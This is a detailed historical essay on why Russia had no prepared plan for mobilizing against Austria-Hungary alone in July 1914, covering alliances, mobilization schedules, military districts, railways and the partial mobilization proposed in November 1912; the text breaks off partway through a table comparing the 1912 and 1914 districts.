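# Russia's missing partial mobilization plan in July 1914 and single-option war planning

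## Mobilization, alliances and the people who decided in July 1914

In the last week of July 1914 the Russian government tried to put military pressure on Austria-Hungary without provoking Germany. Its foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, wanted a partial mobilization, in which the army would call up reservists in the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts (regional commands that administered troops and reservists) and leave the forces facing Germany as they were. The general staff had not prepared for this, because its plans assumed a war against Austria-Hungary and Germany together. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the partial mobilization anyway, late on 29 July, and replaced it the next day with a general mobilization of the whole army and fleet. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, and by 4 August France and Britain were also at war.

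The episode is a case of single-option planning, which means keeping only one prepared option for a whole class of crises. A prepared option already has the orders, assignments, stocks and timetables it needs to begin on command. A paper option has been described or drafted but cannot yet be carried out. In July 1914 general mobilization was a prepared option, while partial mobilization, at least by the staff's own account, was a paper one.

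### From peace strength to war strength

The continental powers raised their armies by conscription. A young man served for some years, then went home as a reservist. No state could afford to keep all these men in uniform, so a peacetime regiment was well below its war strength. Mobilization brought it up to that strength by calling in reservists, horses and transport. In the next stage, called concentration, railways carried the mobilized units to the areas from which they would fight. Hostilities began only when troops crossed a frontier or opened fire.

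A hypothetical infantry regiment based near Kazan, on the Volga, shows the difference between mobilization and concentration. On the first day of mobilization the local authorities post notices, and a carpenter who left the regiment four years ago reports to an assembly point, where he gets boots and a rifle. Farmers bring in horses. Some days later the regiment is complete and has mobilized, but it is still on the Volga, well over a thousand kilometres from any enemy. It has concentrated once trains have taken it to the border of Galicia, the Austrian province next to Russian Poland. Even then nobody has fired a shot, and in principle the government can still stop.

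A mobilization order can be very short, but it is useless without a plan to refer to. On 1 August, the Kaiser ordered the German army and navy to make ready according to their mobilization plans and named 2 August as the first day (*The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*, reproduced in the document collection GHDI). The plans contained everything else. Russia's equivalent was the mobilization schedule, a numbered master plan that fixed who was called up, where they went and when.

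Staffs also compared how quickly their armies could be ready. Sergeev (2014), in *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*, reports that the Russian staff estimated Russia needed sixteen to eighteen days in 1911 and thirteen to fifteen in 1913, while Germany needed twelve and Austria-Hungary sixteen. Reinforcements from the Caucasus and Turkestan would take forty. Sergeev gives these figures while discussing how fast armies could deploy at the front, so they seem to combine mobilization and concentration. In 1913 Russia was one to three days behind Germany, a gap that a government could double by hesitating for a few days.

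The separation between the three stages was disputed. Russian ministers insisted in July that their mobilization did not make war unavoidable. In Germany the stages followed one another closely, and German troops entered Belgium three days after the Kaiser ordered mobilization. G. Frantz, an archivist at the German national archive, argued after the war in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914* that the Russian staff must have known Germany could answer a general mobilization only by opening hostilities at once. He was writing during the quarrel over war guilt, and his argument supported the German side.

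### The alliances

Germany and Austria-Hungary had been allies since 1879. Article I of their treaty, in GHDI's text, obliged each to help the other with its whole war strength if Russia attacked. Italy joined them in 1882 to form the Triple Alliance. According to *Primary Documents - Triple Alliance, 20 May 1882*, Italy's duties applied if France attacked or if an ally was at war with two or more powers. Italy stayed neutral in 1914.

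France and Russia answered with a secret military convention, signed in 1892. *The Franco-Russian Alliance Military Convention* required France to attack Germany with all its available forces if Germany attacked Russia, or if Austria-Hungary did so with German support. Russia had to do the same if Germany attacked France, or if Italy did so with German support. France was to field 1,300,000 men against Germany and Russia 700,000 or 800,000, fast enough that Germany would have to fight in the east and west at the same time.

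Together, the two agreements meant that a Russian attack on Austria-Hungary could draw in both Germany and France. Germany would owe its ally full support, and if Germany then attacked Russia, Russia would call on France. Whether France was obliged to fight was debatable if Russia had struck first, because the preamble of the Franco-Russian convention limited the agreement to a defensive war. Russian diplomats therefore had a strong reason not to look like the aggressor. In practice, France would have had little chance to stand aside, because the German war plan opened with an attack in the west.

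The treaties had different triggers, which mattered for what Sazonov attempted. The German-Austrian treaty came into force if Russia attacked. Mobilization was not an attack, so on the text alone Russia could call up part of its army against Austria-Hungary without obliging Germany to act. But under Article 2 of the Franco-Russian convention, if any member of the Triple Alliance mobilized, France and Russia had to mobilize "immediately and simultaneously the whole of their forces". Read literally, this left no room for a partial Russian mobilization in answer to an Austrian one. At a later conference, where General Dubail spoke for France, the two general staffs held that the allies would need a prior agreement if only Austria-Hungary or Italy mobilized, and they asked their governments to settle the point.

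Vienna did not keep to the letter of its treaty either. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, describes an "alliance automatism" in which each military step called for the next. It reports that the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister thought Austria-Hungary and Germany had to mobilize completely in response to even a partial Russian mobilization. Britain had ties to France and Russia but had made neither a binding promise to fight.

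### From Sarajevo to the ultimatum

On 28 June 1914 Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo. The conspirators had trained in Belgrade and carried weapons from a Serbian state arsenal. According to *July Crisis 1914* (Mombauer 2018, 1914-1918-Online), the head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though the Serbian government had not approved it. Vienna had little proof of any of this at the time. Several of its leaders had wanted a war with Serbia for years, and Franz Ferdinand had been one of those holding them back.

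Austria-Hungary's leaders first sought German support. On 5 July the envoy Alexander von Hoyos reached Berlin, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised full support even if a war between Austria-Hungary and Russia resulted. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". It went further than the treaty of 1879, which required Germany to help only if Russia attacked. On 7 July the joint council of ministers in Vienna agreed to send Serbia demands that it would almost certainly refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, dissented. Everyone at the meeting knew that Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavs, might fight.

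Vienna then held back its ultimatum because many soldiers were away on harvest leave and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was due in St. Petersburg from 21 to 23 July. The ministers did not want the French and Russian leaders to be together when the news arrived. The Austrian envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July, as Poincaré was leaving for home by sea, and gave the Serbs forty-eight hours to reply. He had instructions to break off relations whatever the answer. On Mombauer's account, the crisis had until that evening involved almost only Vienna and Berlin. Russia had heard rumours and received reassurances, and now had two days to react.

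Russian documents date these events thirteen days earlier because the empire still used the Julian calendar rather than the Gregorian calendar of western Europe. *The Russian Orange Book (1914)*, the government's own selection of its diplomatic papers, prints the telegram about the ultimatum from the Russian chargé d'affaires in Belgrade with the date "July 10 (23)". *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia (1914)* puts the next day's ministers' meeting under 11 July, with 24 added in brackets. A Russian order that named 17 July as the first day of mobilization meant 30 July in the Western calendar. Dates from here on are Western.

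### Who controlled what in St. Petersburg

Nicholas II made the final decision on every important step, and no minister or general could lawfully call up the army without his approval. The diplomats and the generals reported to him separately, which left him open to influence from whoever had spoken to him last.

Sazonov ran foreign policy and had no authority over troops, but he had a formal say in starting the Period Preparatory to War, a set of readiness measures before mobilization that stopped short of calling up the army. The Tsar had approved the regulation governing it in March 1913. According to Sergeev, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. An extraordinary cabinet meeting then examined their decision, and the Tsar confirmed it. The regulation divided the empire's borders into four regions where tension might arise: the west,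 the Far East, the Caucasus and Turkestan. The west was the most expensive, at about 50 million rubles, and it was a single region even though it bordered both Germany and Austria-Hungary.

The war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, had pushed through the army reforms of 1909 to 1912, and the staff that wrote the war plans answered to him. Anisimova (2021), in *General Headquarters (Russian Empire)*, points out that, strictly speaking, Russia had no institution called "the general staff" in 1914. The main directorate of the general staff handled operational planning and intelligence, and its head was called the chief of the general staff.

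The chief of the General Staff, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had moved from running the staff academy only in March 1914, less than five months before the crisis broke, according to Brill's *Yanushkevich, Nicolai Nikolaevich*. The biographical sketch *Who's Who - Nikolai Yanushkevich* judges him a better courtier than commander and attributes his appointment partly to the Tsar's liking for him, though much of that verdict rests on his wartime record. Still, he had inherited the plans, and when Sazonov asked him what the army could do, he had to rely on subordinates who knew them better.

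The most important of these subordinates were Yuri Danilov and Sergei Dobrorolsky. Danilov, the quartermaster-general, was in charge of operations and had helped shape the current war plan. While it was being debated, he had pressed for a concentrated attack on the Germans in East Prussia. Dobrorolsky headed the mobilization section. He had served on the staff in St. Petersburg since 1901 and in that section since 1910, and Frantz describes him as Yanushkevich's first adviser on every question of mobilization. If the government wanted a partial mobilization, Dobrorolsky had to prepare the telegrams ordering it.

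Three ministers had to sign a general mobilization order, in addition to the Tsar, before it could go to the telegraph office, and collecting their signatures took Dobrorolsky most of a day. Accounts differ on who the three were. Frantz lists the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs. But Dobrorolsky's memoir describes visits to the navy minister, Ivan Grigorovich, and the interior minister, Nikolai Maklakov, as the historian Konstantin Tarasov notes in *Мобилизация как провокация?* (2023), his introduction to a new Russian edition of the memoir. The interior minister is the likelier signatory, since his ministry was one of the five whose costs went into the estimate for the 1913 regulation and the foreign ministry was not. If that is right, Sazonov could help to start the preparatory period, but his signature was not needed for mobilization itself, and his influence on that decision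 depended on persuading the Tsar.

Dobrorolsky is also the main witness to what happened inside the staff, but his account needs care. He published his memoir as an émigré in Belgrade in 1921, and German and French writers immediately used it in the argument over war guilt. Tarasov thinks he exaggerated his own foresight by presenting himself as the one officer who had seen from the start that war with Germany was coming. Dobrorolsky wrote that in the days after the ultimatum war was already *predreshena*, an impersonal and rather fatalistic word for something settled in advance. The French and German versions translated this as something decided, and English-speaking historians who worked from them have quoted it in a form that suggests Russia's rulers had made up their minds.

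### The missing middle course

The Russian government clearly meant partial mobilization to be stronger than a protest and weaker than a threat to Germany. In a statement of 2 August, as given in Vancouver Island University's *The July Crisis*, Sazonov explained that Russia could not remain indifferent to Serbia's fate and had therefore thought it necessary to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan districts.

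According to Dobrorolsky, the staff's preparatory work in 1914 had not provided for a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and improvising one would wreck a general mobilization if it had to follow a few days later. He had an interest in saying so, because it made the general mobilization look unavoidable. Yet Frantz, who blamed that mobilization for unleashing the war and had every motive to prove him wrong, saw no reason to doubt him on this point. A first-person account from the crisis, excerpted in *Russian mobilization*, also supports it. The narrator asks whether Russia could limit itself to a partial mobilization for the time being, and is told that the senior officers have just examined the question. If Russia mobilized only the thirteen corps meant for Austria-Hungary and Germany entered the war the next day, Russia could not defend its frontiers in Poland and facing East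 Prussia.

This is odd, because Austria-Hungary was the main opponent in the variant of the war plan that the Russian staff considered more likely, and four armies were to march against it. The staff had planned that campaign in detail, but only as part of a war in which two more armies went to the German front.

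## How Russia's mobilization schedule was built and why it had no Austria-only version

Russian staff officers had been planning for a war against both Germany and Austria-Hungary since the two became allies in 1879. They argued mainly about which to attack first. Nikolai Obruchev, the chief of staff who negotiated the military convention with France, wanted to destroy Austria-Hungary at once, because he expected that its Slav soldiers would not fight Russia. His French counterpart, General Boisdeffre, replied that Russia had to attack the most dangerous enemy first. He never changed Obruchev's mind, as Luntinen (1984) recounts in *French Information on the Russian War Plans 1880-1914*, a history based on the reports of French military attachés.

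According to Sergeev, the mobilization schedule of 1890 had two options, one if Germany threw its main attack against Russia and the other if Germany turned all its forces on France. The staff was still using these two options in 1914, and both assumed that Germany would be at war.

After Russia's defeat by Japan in 1905, its planners reconsidered which of the two enemies to attack first. Birula (1925), in *Ruský strategický plán ve válce r. 1914—1918*, reports the opinion of a General Voronin that the only correct plan was the one Fyodor Palitsyn, then head of the general staff, drew up in 1908. Under it, Russia would have defended against Germany, destroyed the Austro-Hungarian armies and then marched on Berlin through Prague and Silesia. Even this plan, which directed nearly all of Russia's force against Austria-Hungary, was for a war with the whole alliance.

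### From defence to attack, 1910 to 1912

In 1910 the staff reversed Palitsyn's priorities. It saw two ways to fight Germany, which was richer and better organized than Russia. The army could keep large forces permanently near the frontier behind a belt of fortresses, or it could gather its armies well inside Russia and advance later. The staff chose the second option in Schedule 18, the plan of 1910. War Minister Sukhomlinov and the officers who wrote the schedule thought modernizing the fortresses would cost too much, and they worried that Turkey or even Japan might attack while the army was busy in the west. In the reforms of those years the army also moved 128 infantry battalions from the border regions to the interior provinces, which lengthened their railway journey to any western front and made the army more dependent on its timetable.

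According to Walsh (2016), in *The Russian Army and the Conduct of Operations in 1914*, the 1910 plan would have placed four armies against East Prussia and only one against the Austrians in Galicia, with two more guarding St. Petersburg and the Romanian border. Russia would in effect have given up Poland at the start so that it could mobilize safely. Critics called the plan too passive, but Walsh thinks it may have been a realistic estimate of what the army could do.

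The critics disagreed with one another. Some expected Germany to attack France first, which would leave the Russian armies on the Prussian border waiting for an invasion that did not come. Others saw Austria-Hungary as the weaker opponent and Galicia as the better prize, according to Roads to the Great War's *What Was Russia's War Plan in 1914?* (2019), an article on a popular history site. The two main voices in the army were Mikhail Alekseev, of the Kiev Military District, and Danilov, the quartermaster-general. Alekseev wanted to take Budapest and then Vienna. Danilov wanted to strike the Germans in East Prussia, occupy Königsberg and so straighten the frontier of Russian Poland, which jutted westward between East Prussia and Galicia. He calculated that Russia would have about sixty days to do this while the main German forces marched on Paris.

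The senior generals met on 5 March 1912 and gave each man part of what he wanted. Under the new plan, which Sergeev calls Schedule 19, Russia would attack Germany in the north-west and Austria-Hungary in the south-west, starting both offensives before general mobilization was complete. Jacob Kipp, in the Soviet Army Studies Office's *Mass, Mobility, and the Red Army's Road to Operational Art, 1918-1936*, points out that the plan did not mass a decisive force against either enemy, and cites the military historian Andrei Zaionchkovskii's complaint that it scattered the army's resources.

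The compromise also made the schedule harder to split up. Under the 1912 plan, mobilization, concentration and the opening attacks overlapped, whereas a defensive army can finish calling up its men first. The attacks would begin on two fronts that drew on the same interior provinces and railways.

### The promise to France

France had wanted an early Russian attack on Germany since the first staff talks. The convention of 1892 fixed the size of the Russian force but did not commit it to a particular day. Russia made that commitment in later meetings between Joseph Joffre, the chief of the French general staff, and Yakov Zhilinsky, his Russian counterpart until Yanushkevich replaced him in 1914. In August 1913 Zhilinsky told Joffre that he would have 800,000 men on the German border by the fifteenth day of mobilization and would begin advancing immediately afterwards. Nicholas II then assured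 Joffre, "You can count on me and my army".

The French and Russian general staffs agreed on a programme of new railways towards Russia's western frontier, and France offered Russia 500 million francs a year on condition that it built the strategic lines within four years. Russia's finance minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, tried to substitute lines that would be more useful for trade.

Later writers criticized Zhilinsky's promise as rash. Luntinen defends it, because the Russian concentration plan did put eight or nine army corps on the Prussian frontier by the fifteenth day. This supports the date Zhilinsky promised better than the number of men. In its first estimate of what Russia could send, the French staff counted eleven corps as 700,000 to 800,000 men. At that rate, eight or nine corps came to roughly 500,000 to 650,000.

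Russia refused Joffre's request to stop holding back troops against Sweden and Turkey, and none of its plans included the advance from Poland towards Berlin that the French kept requesting for the first weeks. But its promise to attack Germany by the fifteenth day of mobilization left little room for a mobilization against Austria-Hungary alone. The troops that were to attack East Prussia had to start calling up their reservists on the first day, and each day's delay might leave France facing most of the German army without help for another day.

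Russia's border guards came under the finance ministry in peacetime. Until about 1910, their main task in a war was to retreat from the frontier, destroying bridges and railways as they went. Lukashevich (2024), in *Mobilisation plans of a Separate Border Guard Corps of the Russian Empire*, shows that between 1911 and 1913 they received more active tasks across the border, such as reconnaissance and disrupting the enemy's mobilization. He attributes the change partly to the need to take into account the plans of Russia's ally, France.

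### Variants A and G

The 1912 plan had two variants. Variant A, named after Austria, applied if Germany sent its main forces against France and left only a few corps in the east. Variant G, named after Germany, applied if Germany made its main attack on Russia. The staff considered the second case less likely.

| Plan | Armies facing Germany | Armies facing Austria-Hungary |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 plan | First, Second, Fourth, Fifth | Third |
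| 1912, variant A | First, Second | Third, Fourth, Fifth, Eighth |
| 1912, variant G | First, Second, Fourth | Third, Fifth, Eighth |

The first row follows Walsh and the other two follow Sergeev. Walsh leaves the Eighth Army out of both 1912 variants, but the two historians agree that the Fourth Army was the one that changed fronts and that Russia would fight both enemies under either variant. Under A it would try to defeat Austria-Hungary decisively, while under G it would only keep the Austrians away from the rear of the armies fighting Germany. The instructions for East Prussia were almost identical in both.

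The lists of corps that French attachés sent home from Russia in 1912 also show that the same army would mobilize whether the German threat was strong or weak. If it was strong, meaning more than twenty-five divisions, Russia would put 816 infantry battalions on the German frontier and 504 on the Austrian. If it was weak, the figures were 688 and 632, for the same total of 1,320. The difference was 128 battalions, or four corps (the XVII, XIX, XXIII and XXV), which would go to the Austrian frontier instead. With them, thirteen corps faced Austria-Hungary, the same number that senior officers gave in July 1914 when they argued against a partial mobilization.

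The French lists probably do not match the final plan exactly. They assign slightly more than half the infantry to the German frontier even when the German threat was weak, but Sergeev gives the south-western front 728 battalions. Luntinen warns that the details varied from one plan to the next.

The staff could postpone the choice between A and G until mobilization was well under way. Roads to the Great War puts the deadline at the ninth day. One of the French reports describes how this could work, with eleven corps opposite Prussia and nine opposite Austria by the twentieth day, and four more waiting at Brest, on the railway between Moscow and Warsaw, ready to join either group. The planners knew how to leave a decision open when they expected to need it, and had done so to allow for uncertainty about how strong the Germans would be. They had made no similar allowance for the possibility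 that Germany would not fight.

### Why the staff wrote no third variant

The staff did plan for a war against a single enemy in the Caucasus. Sergeev describes three scenarios there, including a war against the Ottoman Empire alone, which the staff prepared for even though they considered it the least likely. This did not disturb the plan for the west, because the Caucasus was a separate theatre with its own troops. But a plan for fighting only Austria-Hungary would have used many of the same men, trains and stations as the plan for fighting both Austria-Hungary and Germany.

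The staff also had a good reason to think an Austria-only plan useless. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary obliged it to fight if Russia attacked, so it would have been imprudent to send most of the army into Galicia without guarding against an attack from East Prussia. This reasoning was sound for planning a war, but it was less useful to Sazonov, who wanted to threaten Austria-Hungary without fighting. He needed a mobilization that could stop short of war, whereas the staff had planned its mobilizations as the opening of a campaign.

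Nobody was responsible for checking whether the schedule suited the foreign minister's purposes. In *War Planning and Initial Operations in the Russian Context*, a chapter in the volume edited by Hamilton and Herwig (2009), Bruce Menning blames the autocracy for dividing political and military responsibilities in a way that prevented proper cooperation on strategy and war planning. In the Russian article *Военные планы и стратегия России накануне Первой мировой войны*, Sergeev (2015) puts more of the blame on individuals. He thinks that the higher administration, and Nicholas II in particular, could not unite the departments behind one general plan. War minister Sukhomlinov had proposed a partial mobilization in November 1912, but by 1914 the staff had not turned the idea into a prepared option.

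Finally, mobilization plans took a lot of work to prepare. The 1910 plan for the border guards of the Warsaw region had thirty-seven sections. The guards' headquarters sent it back that June because some offices had not answered the drafters' questions and because it did not match the commander's latest orders. Lukashevich writes that the revision took another two years. A second complete schedule for the whole army would have meant repeating this kind of correspondence in every district and then keeping both versions up to date.

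### Which schedule was in force in July 1914

Accounts number the plans differently. Sergeev calls the 1910 plan Schedule 18 and the 1912 plan Schedule 19. Walsh calls the 1910 plan Plan 19 and the 1912 plan an updated Plan 19, and Roads to the Great War also dates the original Schedule 19 to 1910.

Using papers in the Kyiv regional archive, Kovalenko (2019) found in *Kyiv Military District in Mobilization Plans of the Russian Empire* that officials listed changes to the 1910 mobilization schedule after test mobilizations in 1912 and 1913. They corrected the numbers of reservists, horses and carts in Kiev province and its neighbours. In March 1914 the head of the mobilization section in St. Petersburg, the post Dobrorolsky held, sent out a circular about further corrections to the 1910 schedule.

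In July 1914 officials were still working with the 1910 schedule. The most likely explanation is that in 1912 the generals changed where the armies would go but kept the older call-up arrangements, with amendments. The plan in force in July 1914, usually called Schedule 19, would then be the 1910 schedule as revised in 1912. If so, this may have added to the trouble, because the army's main force was now to go against Austria-Hungary, while its lists of who reported where dated back to a plan that had sent four armies against Germany.

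Schedule 20 was supposed to replace the existing schedule as part of the Great Programme, an expansion that would have added 480,000 men to the peacetime army by 1917. A circular of March 1914 provisionally set 14 September (1 September in the Russian calendar) as the date for entering the corrections. Schedule 20 was still unfinished when the war began, six weeks before that date.

Kovalenko also gives an example from Kiev county, where in June 1914 the conscription office calculated when the reservists of each rural district would report. The 535 men of Demiivka, about five kilometres from the city, would receive notice at three in the morning on the first day. They would have twenty-four hours to settle their affairs and two hours to walk in, and were due at the assembly point at six on the second morning. The 287 men of Cherniakhiv, about sixty-six kilometres away, would travel in ninety-six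 carts, changing carts twice and sleeping one night on the road. If the crossing over the river Stuhna was out of use, they would follow another route with its own timetable and arrive three hours later.

The county plans had three main parts. Two covered the reservists and the militia in a general mobilization, and the third was a separate table for reservists in a partial mobilization. The table complicates the staff's claim that it had made no provision for a partial mobilization. Local officials could use it to see whom to call and when to expect them, but a war plan must also specify which unit each man joins, which train the unit takes and where it fights, and a county office could not decide any of that. It is also unclear whether the office drew up the table for the schedule in force or for the new one, Schedule 20. Officials in Kiev province had begun this round of work in March,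 a day after the circular from St. Petersburg, so the table may well have been part of the preparations for the new schedule.

### How the military districts depended on one another

Sazonov's partial mobilization covered the military districts of Kiev and Odessa, in the south-west near Austria-Hungary and Romania, and Moscow and Kazan, deep in the interior. District boundaries showed where units were based in peacetime, but not where they would go in a war or where their reservists would come from, so the four districts' apparent distance from Germany on a map was misleading.

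Frantz points out in his commentary on Dobrorolsky's memoir that many units from Moscow and Kazan were to concentrate in the Warsaw district, on either its Prussian or its Galician border. The district covered most of Russian Poland and bordered both enemies. Under variant A, the line of armies facing Austria-Hungary ran from Ivangorod, in the Warsaw district, through Lublin and Kholm to Dubno and Proskurov. In the French lists, five of the thirteen corps for the Austrian front were to assemble in southern Poland. Three of them, the XIV, XIX and XXIII Corps, were stationed in the Warsaw district in peacetime, so they would not mobilize if the government left Warsaw out. The other two, the XVII and XXV, came from the Moscow district. They would have to arrive in a district that had not mobilized, or go somewhere for which they had no timetable.

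Dobrorolsky told Yanushkevich that a partial mobilization would require improvising an entirely new deployment against Austria-Hungary and would leave the whole northern front of Galicia open.

The government could have added the Warsaw district to the list, but a partial mobilization was meant to reassure Germany, and including Warsaw would have undone that. The district had five corps in peacetime, with about 80,000 infantrymen and 23,000 cavalry. Many of these troops had to garrison the fortresses until reserve units relieved them, so a call-up in Poland would free them to take the field. France also wanted them as a standing threat. In 1913 Joffre told Zhilinsky that it would be best if the Warsaw troops worried the Germans even in peacetime, and Zhilinsky answered that he was forming another corps there. German officers could hardly have seen mobilization in such a district as aimed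 only at Austria-Hungary.

Reservists also crossed district boundaries. Moscow and Kazan were the populous Great Russian heartland, and according to Frantz, most of the reservists intended for other districts reported there. The army's policy on nationalities may be part of the reason. Luntinen writes that at least three-quarters of the men in every unit had to be Russians, a category that included Ukrainians and Belarusians, and the regiments in Poland could not recruit enough of them locally. The system was not consistent, though. A French observer reported that most of the reservists who would join the regiments in Poland were Poles, up to eighty in a company, and that their officers were nervous about it.

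### A toy example of the reservist problem

This example uses invented numbers. An interior district has 100,000 reservists, of whom 60,000 belong to the district's own units and 40,000 to units in a frontier district facing Germany. In a general mobilization, the 40,000 board trains on the third day and the frontier units are complete on the sixth. The frontier district needs three days to collect its horses and carts.

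The government mobilizes only the interior district on day 1, then orders general mobilization on day 4. The frontier units would have been complete on day 6 if it had ordered general mobilization at the start, or on day 9 if it had done nothing until day 4. Their completion date now depends on what the staff did with the 40,000 between the two orders.

Russia could have called up only the 60,000 and left the other men at home. The others would then have received their notices on day 4, boarded trains on day 6 and completed the frontier units on day 9. This would have been no worse than waiting, but it would have required lists that separated the men by destination, and trains that were free on day 6, when the interior units might still have been using the line.

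It could have called up all 100,000 and held the 40,000 at their assembly points. They would have been ready by day 3 and could have left as soon as the general order arrived on day 4. They would have reached the frontier on day 7, by which time the horses would have been ready too, so the units would have been only one day late. This solution is quite good on paper, but somebody would have had to feed and house 40,000 men who had no unit with them, and keep trains standing by for a journey that might never happen. If the crisis had ended peacefully, the men would have lost days of work in the middle of the harvest for nothing.

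The staff could also have sent the 40,000 reservists to the frontier as usual. They would have left on day 3, and the units would have been complete on day 6, with no delay. The drawback would have been political, because trains would have been carrying reservists towards the German border from day 3 and the mobilization would have been partial only in name.

The army could also have put these reservists into units bound for Galicia, which might have been short of men because some of their own reservists lived in districts that had not mobilized. When the general order arrived on day 4, the frontier units would then have been missing 40,000 men. Officers could have pulled the reservists out again, breaking up units already moving against Austria-Hungary, or left them there and looked for replacements. The schedule gave no date for completing the frontier units in this case because nobody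 had written a timetable for it.

A switching cost is the delay and disorder caused by starting one plan and then changing to another. In this example, the delay ranges from zero to an unknown number of days, and the solutions that cause less delay require someone to have made the lists and reserved the trains beforehand. Frantz gives no figures for the actual transfers out of Moscow and Kazan, so the example shows how the problem works but not how large it was.

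### The trains

The schedule tied all these movements together because they shared a small number of railways. The French staff counted eight lines from the interior of Russia to the western frontier. The railways first needed five or six days to switch from civilian to military traffic, and even then they kept a quarter of their capacity for civilian needs. An army corps filled about 130 trains. A good double-track line, such as the one from Moscow through Brest to Warsaw, could carry thirty-two military trains a day, so a single corps occupied it for four days. The single-track line from St. Petersburg through Riga to Kovno could carry only fourteen a day, so moving a corps would have taken more than nine days.

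There were far more corps than railway lines, so several had to follow one another along the same track. Removing one corps left a gap that the next could fill only if its men, horses and guns were ready early. Sending a corps to a different station put its trains into another line's traffic and delayed whatever was behind them. To move only the troops for Galicia, a staff officer would have had to go through every line, decide what to do with the gaps, and choose which trains to keep back in case the government ordered general mobilization a few days later.

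The railwaymen and soldiers had little practice in loading and unloading troop trains. In December 1913 the Bulgarian military attaché estimated that Russia could finish its concentration by the seventeenth day. His British colleague, Alfred Knox, did not believe it, partly because "entrainment and detrainment are never practiced". Knox was judging the existing timetable, and a new one drawn up in a few days would have been even harder to carry out. Historians disagree about whether these difficulties made a partial mobilization impossible or only slow and risky.

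### The reform planned for the end of 1914

The general staff knew that the districts depended too much on one another. Frantz cites Dobrorolsky as saying that the staff planned to have a revised mobilization procedure ready by the end of 1914 that would let each district mobilize by itself. The date suggests that this reform was part of the work on Schedule 20, though Frantz does not give the new schedule's number.

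The reform would have removed the problem in the toy example. With each district able to fill its units with its own reservists, at least when necessary, Moscow and Kazan could have mobilized without taking men from Warsaw or Vilna. The reform alone would not have solved the other difficulties. Units from the interior would still have needed somewhere to concentrate against Austria-Hungary, the Warsaw district would still have bordered Germany, and the trains would still have needed a separate timetable. Dobrorolsky did not think Russia could have waited for these changes. He wrote that Russia's enemies were unlikely to put off the war until 1915, when the army reforms would have improved its chances considerably.

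## The partial mobilization proposed in November 1912

Russian ministers argued about mobilizing against only Austria-Hungary in November 1912, twenty months before Sazonov tried it. War Minister Sukhomlinov proposed it during the First Balkan War, which began in October 1912 when Montenegro, Serbia, Bulgaria and Greece attacked the Ottoman Empire. Serbian troops advanced to the Adriatic coast, where Austria-Hungary would not let Serbia keep a port. Russia supported Serbia's claims, at least at first.

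As the dispute grew, Austria-Hungary strengthened its army in Galicia. *The Legacy of Agent No. 25* (Menning, 2019) reconstructs the build-up from Russian military archives. Vienna secretly mobilized the three corps based in Galicia in peacetime and added separate battalions and squadrons from the interior, until it had the equivalent of five full corps on the Russian frontier. The reinforcement was only 75,000 to 85,000 men, but they were close to the railway through Lublin, Kholm and Kovel, where Russia's Fourth and Fifth Armies were supposed to assemble. Two understrength Russian corps guarded that railway, and two more covered the frontier of the Kiev district.

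### The meeting of 23 November

Nicholas II called several ministers to his residence at Tsarskoe Selo on 23 November, including Vladimir Kokovtsov, who had been both prime minister and finance minister since 1911. Kokovtsov's memoirs, *Out of My Past*, are the main source for the meeting. The Hoover Institution Library & Archives hold a manuscript, and an English translation came out at Stanford in 1935.

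According to Kokovtsov, the Tsar told the ministers that he, Sukhomlinov and the commanders of the frontier districts had agreed on a partial mobilization. The army would mobilize the whole Kiev military district and part of the Warsaw district, and prepare to mobilize the Odessa district. The telegrams were ready to send. Nicholas stressed that the measure concerned only Austria-Hungary and that he intended no step against Germany.

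Kokovtsov objected that Russia's opponents would see the measure as a mobilization, whatever the Russian government called it, and would answer with war. Germany was bound to support its ally. He also complained that nobody had consulted France, which might then consider itself free of its obligations. The complaint was fair, because the French and Russian staffs had held that the allies needed a prior agreement if Austria-Hungary mobilized alone. By Kokovtsov's account, Sazonov had not known about the plan beforehand and sided with him. Kokovtsov suggested that the army instead keep the conscripts who were due to go home, and the Tsar gave way.

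Kokovtsov's prediction about Germany was plausible. In early December a Russian spy in Vienna, Agent No. 25, reported that Germany would send six mobilized corps against Russia if war came. Menning thinks the agent was probably Alfred Redl, an Austro-Hungarian colonel who had worked in counter-intelligence. But Kokovtsov's general rule that mobilization brings war did not hold even in those weeks. In late November the agent counted seven Austro-Hungarian corps mobilizing without their supply services, and Russia did not attack. Vienna's secrecy may have helped, because neither government had to respond in public.

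### What the Tsar did instead

Keeping the conscripts in service was a much smaller step than calling up reservists. These men were already in barracks, with uniforms and rifles, so the army did not need to requisition horses or clear the railways. Menning estimates that the measure gave each of the four frontier corps about 10,000 extra men. The total of about 40,000 was around half the number Austria-Hungary had added on its side of the frontier.

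Menning's archival sources show that Nicholas kept the senior class of conscripts in service from late October in the Russian calendar (the first half of November in the West), so the measure was already in force when Kokovtsov claims to have suggested it. Kokovtsov may have proposed prolonging it and later remembered this as the original idea. On 24 December Nicholas did extend the men's service beyond the Russian New Year and moved some cavalry closer to the frontier.

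Archival records independently confirm the Austrian build-up and the retention of the conscripts, but historians usually rely on Kokovtsov alone for the exchange between the ministers, including the list of districts. He wrote in exile, after losing office early in 1914, and he and Sukhomlinov had been on bad terms for years. He portrays himself as stopping a reckless colleague from starting a European war. That is a reason to doubt the details of the conversation, though probably not the existence of the proposal.

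Intelligence also made it easier to wait. In a letter dated 17 November, Agent No. 25 reported that the war ministry was preparing hard but the foreign ministry was undecided. The letter reached St. Petersburg on 28 November, five days after the meeting, and the staff included it in a report to the Tsar two days later. Another message led the Russians to expect an ultimatum on 15 December. The day passed quietly, which suggested that war was not imminent. By then the great powers were also negotiating in London, and in March 1913 Austria-Hungary and Russia agreed to reduce their forces.

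### The districts of 1912 and 1914

The two partial mobilizations had the same opponent but covered rather different parts of the empire.

| Military district | Proposal of November 1912 | Order of July 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Kiev | Mobilize | Mobilize |
| Warsaw | Mobilize part | Leave out |
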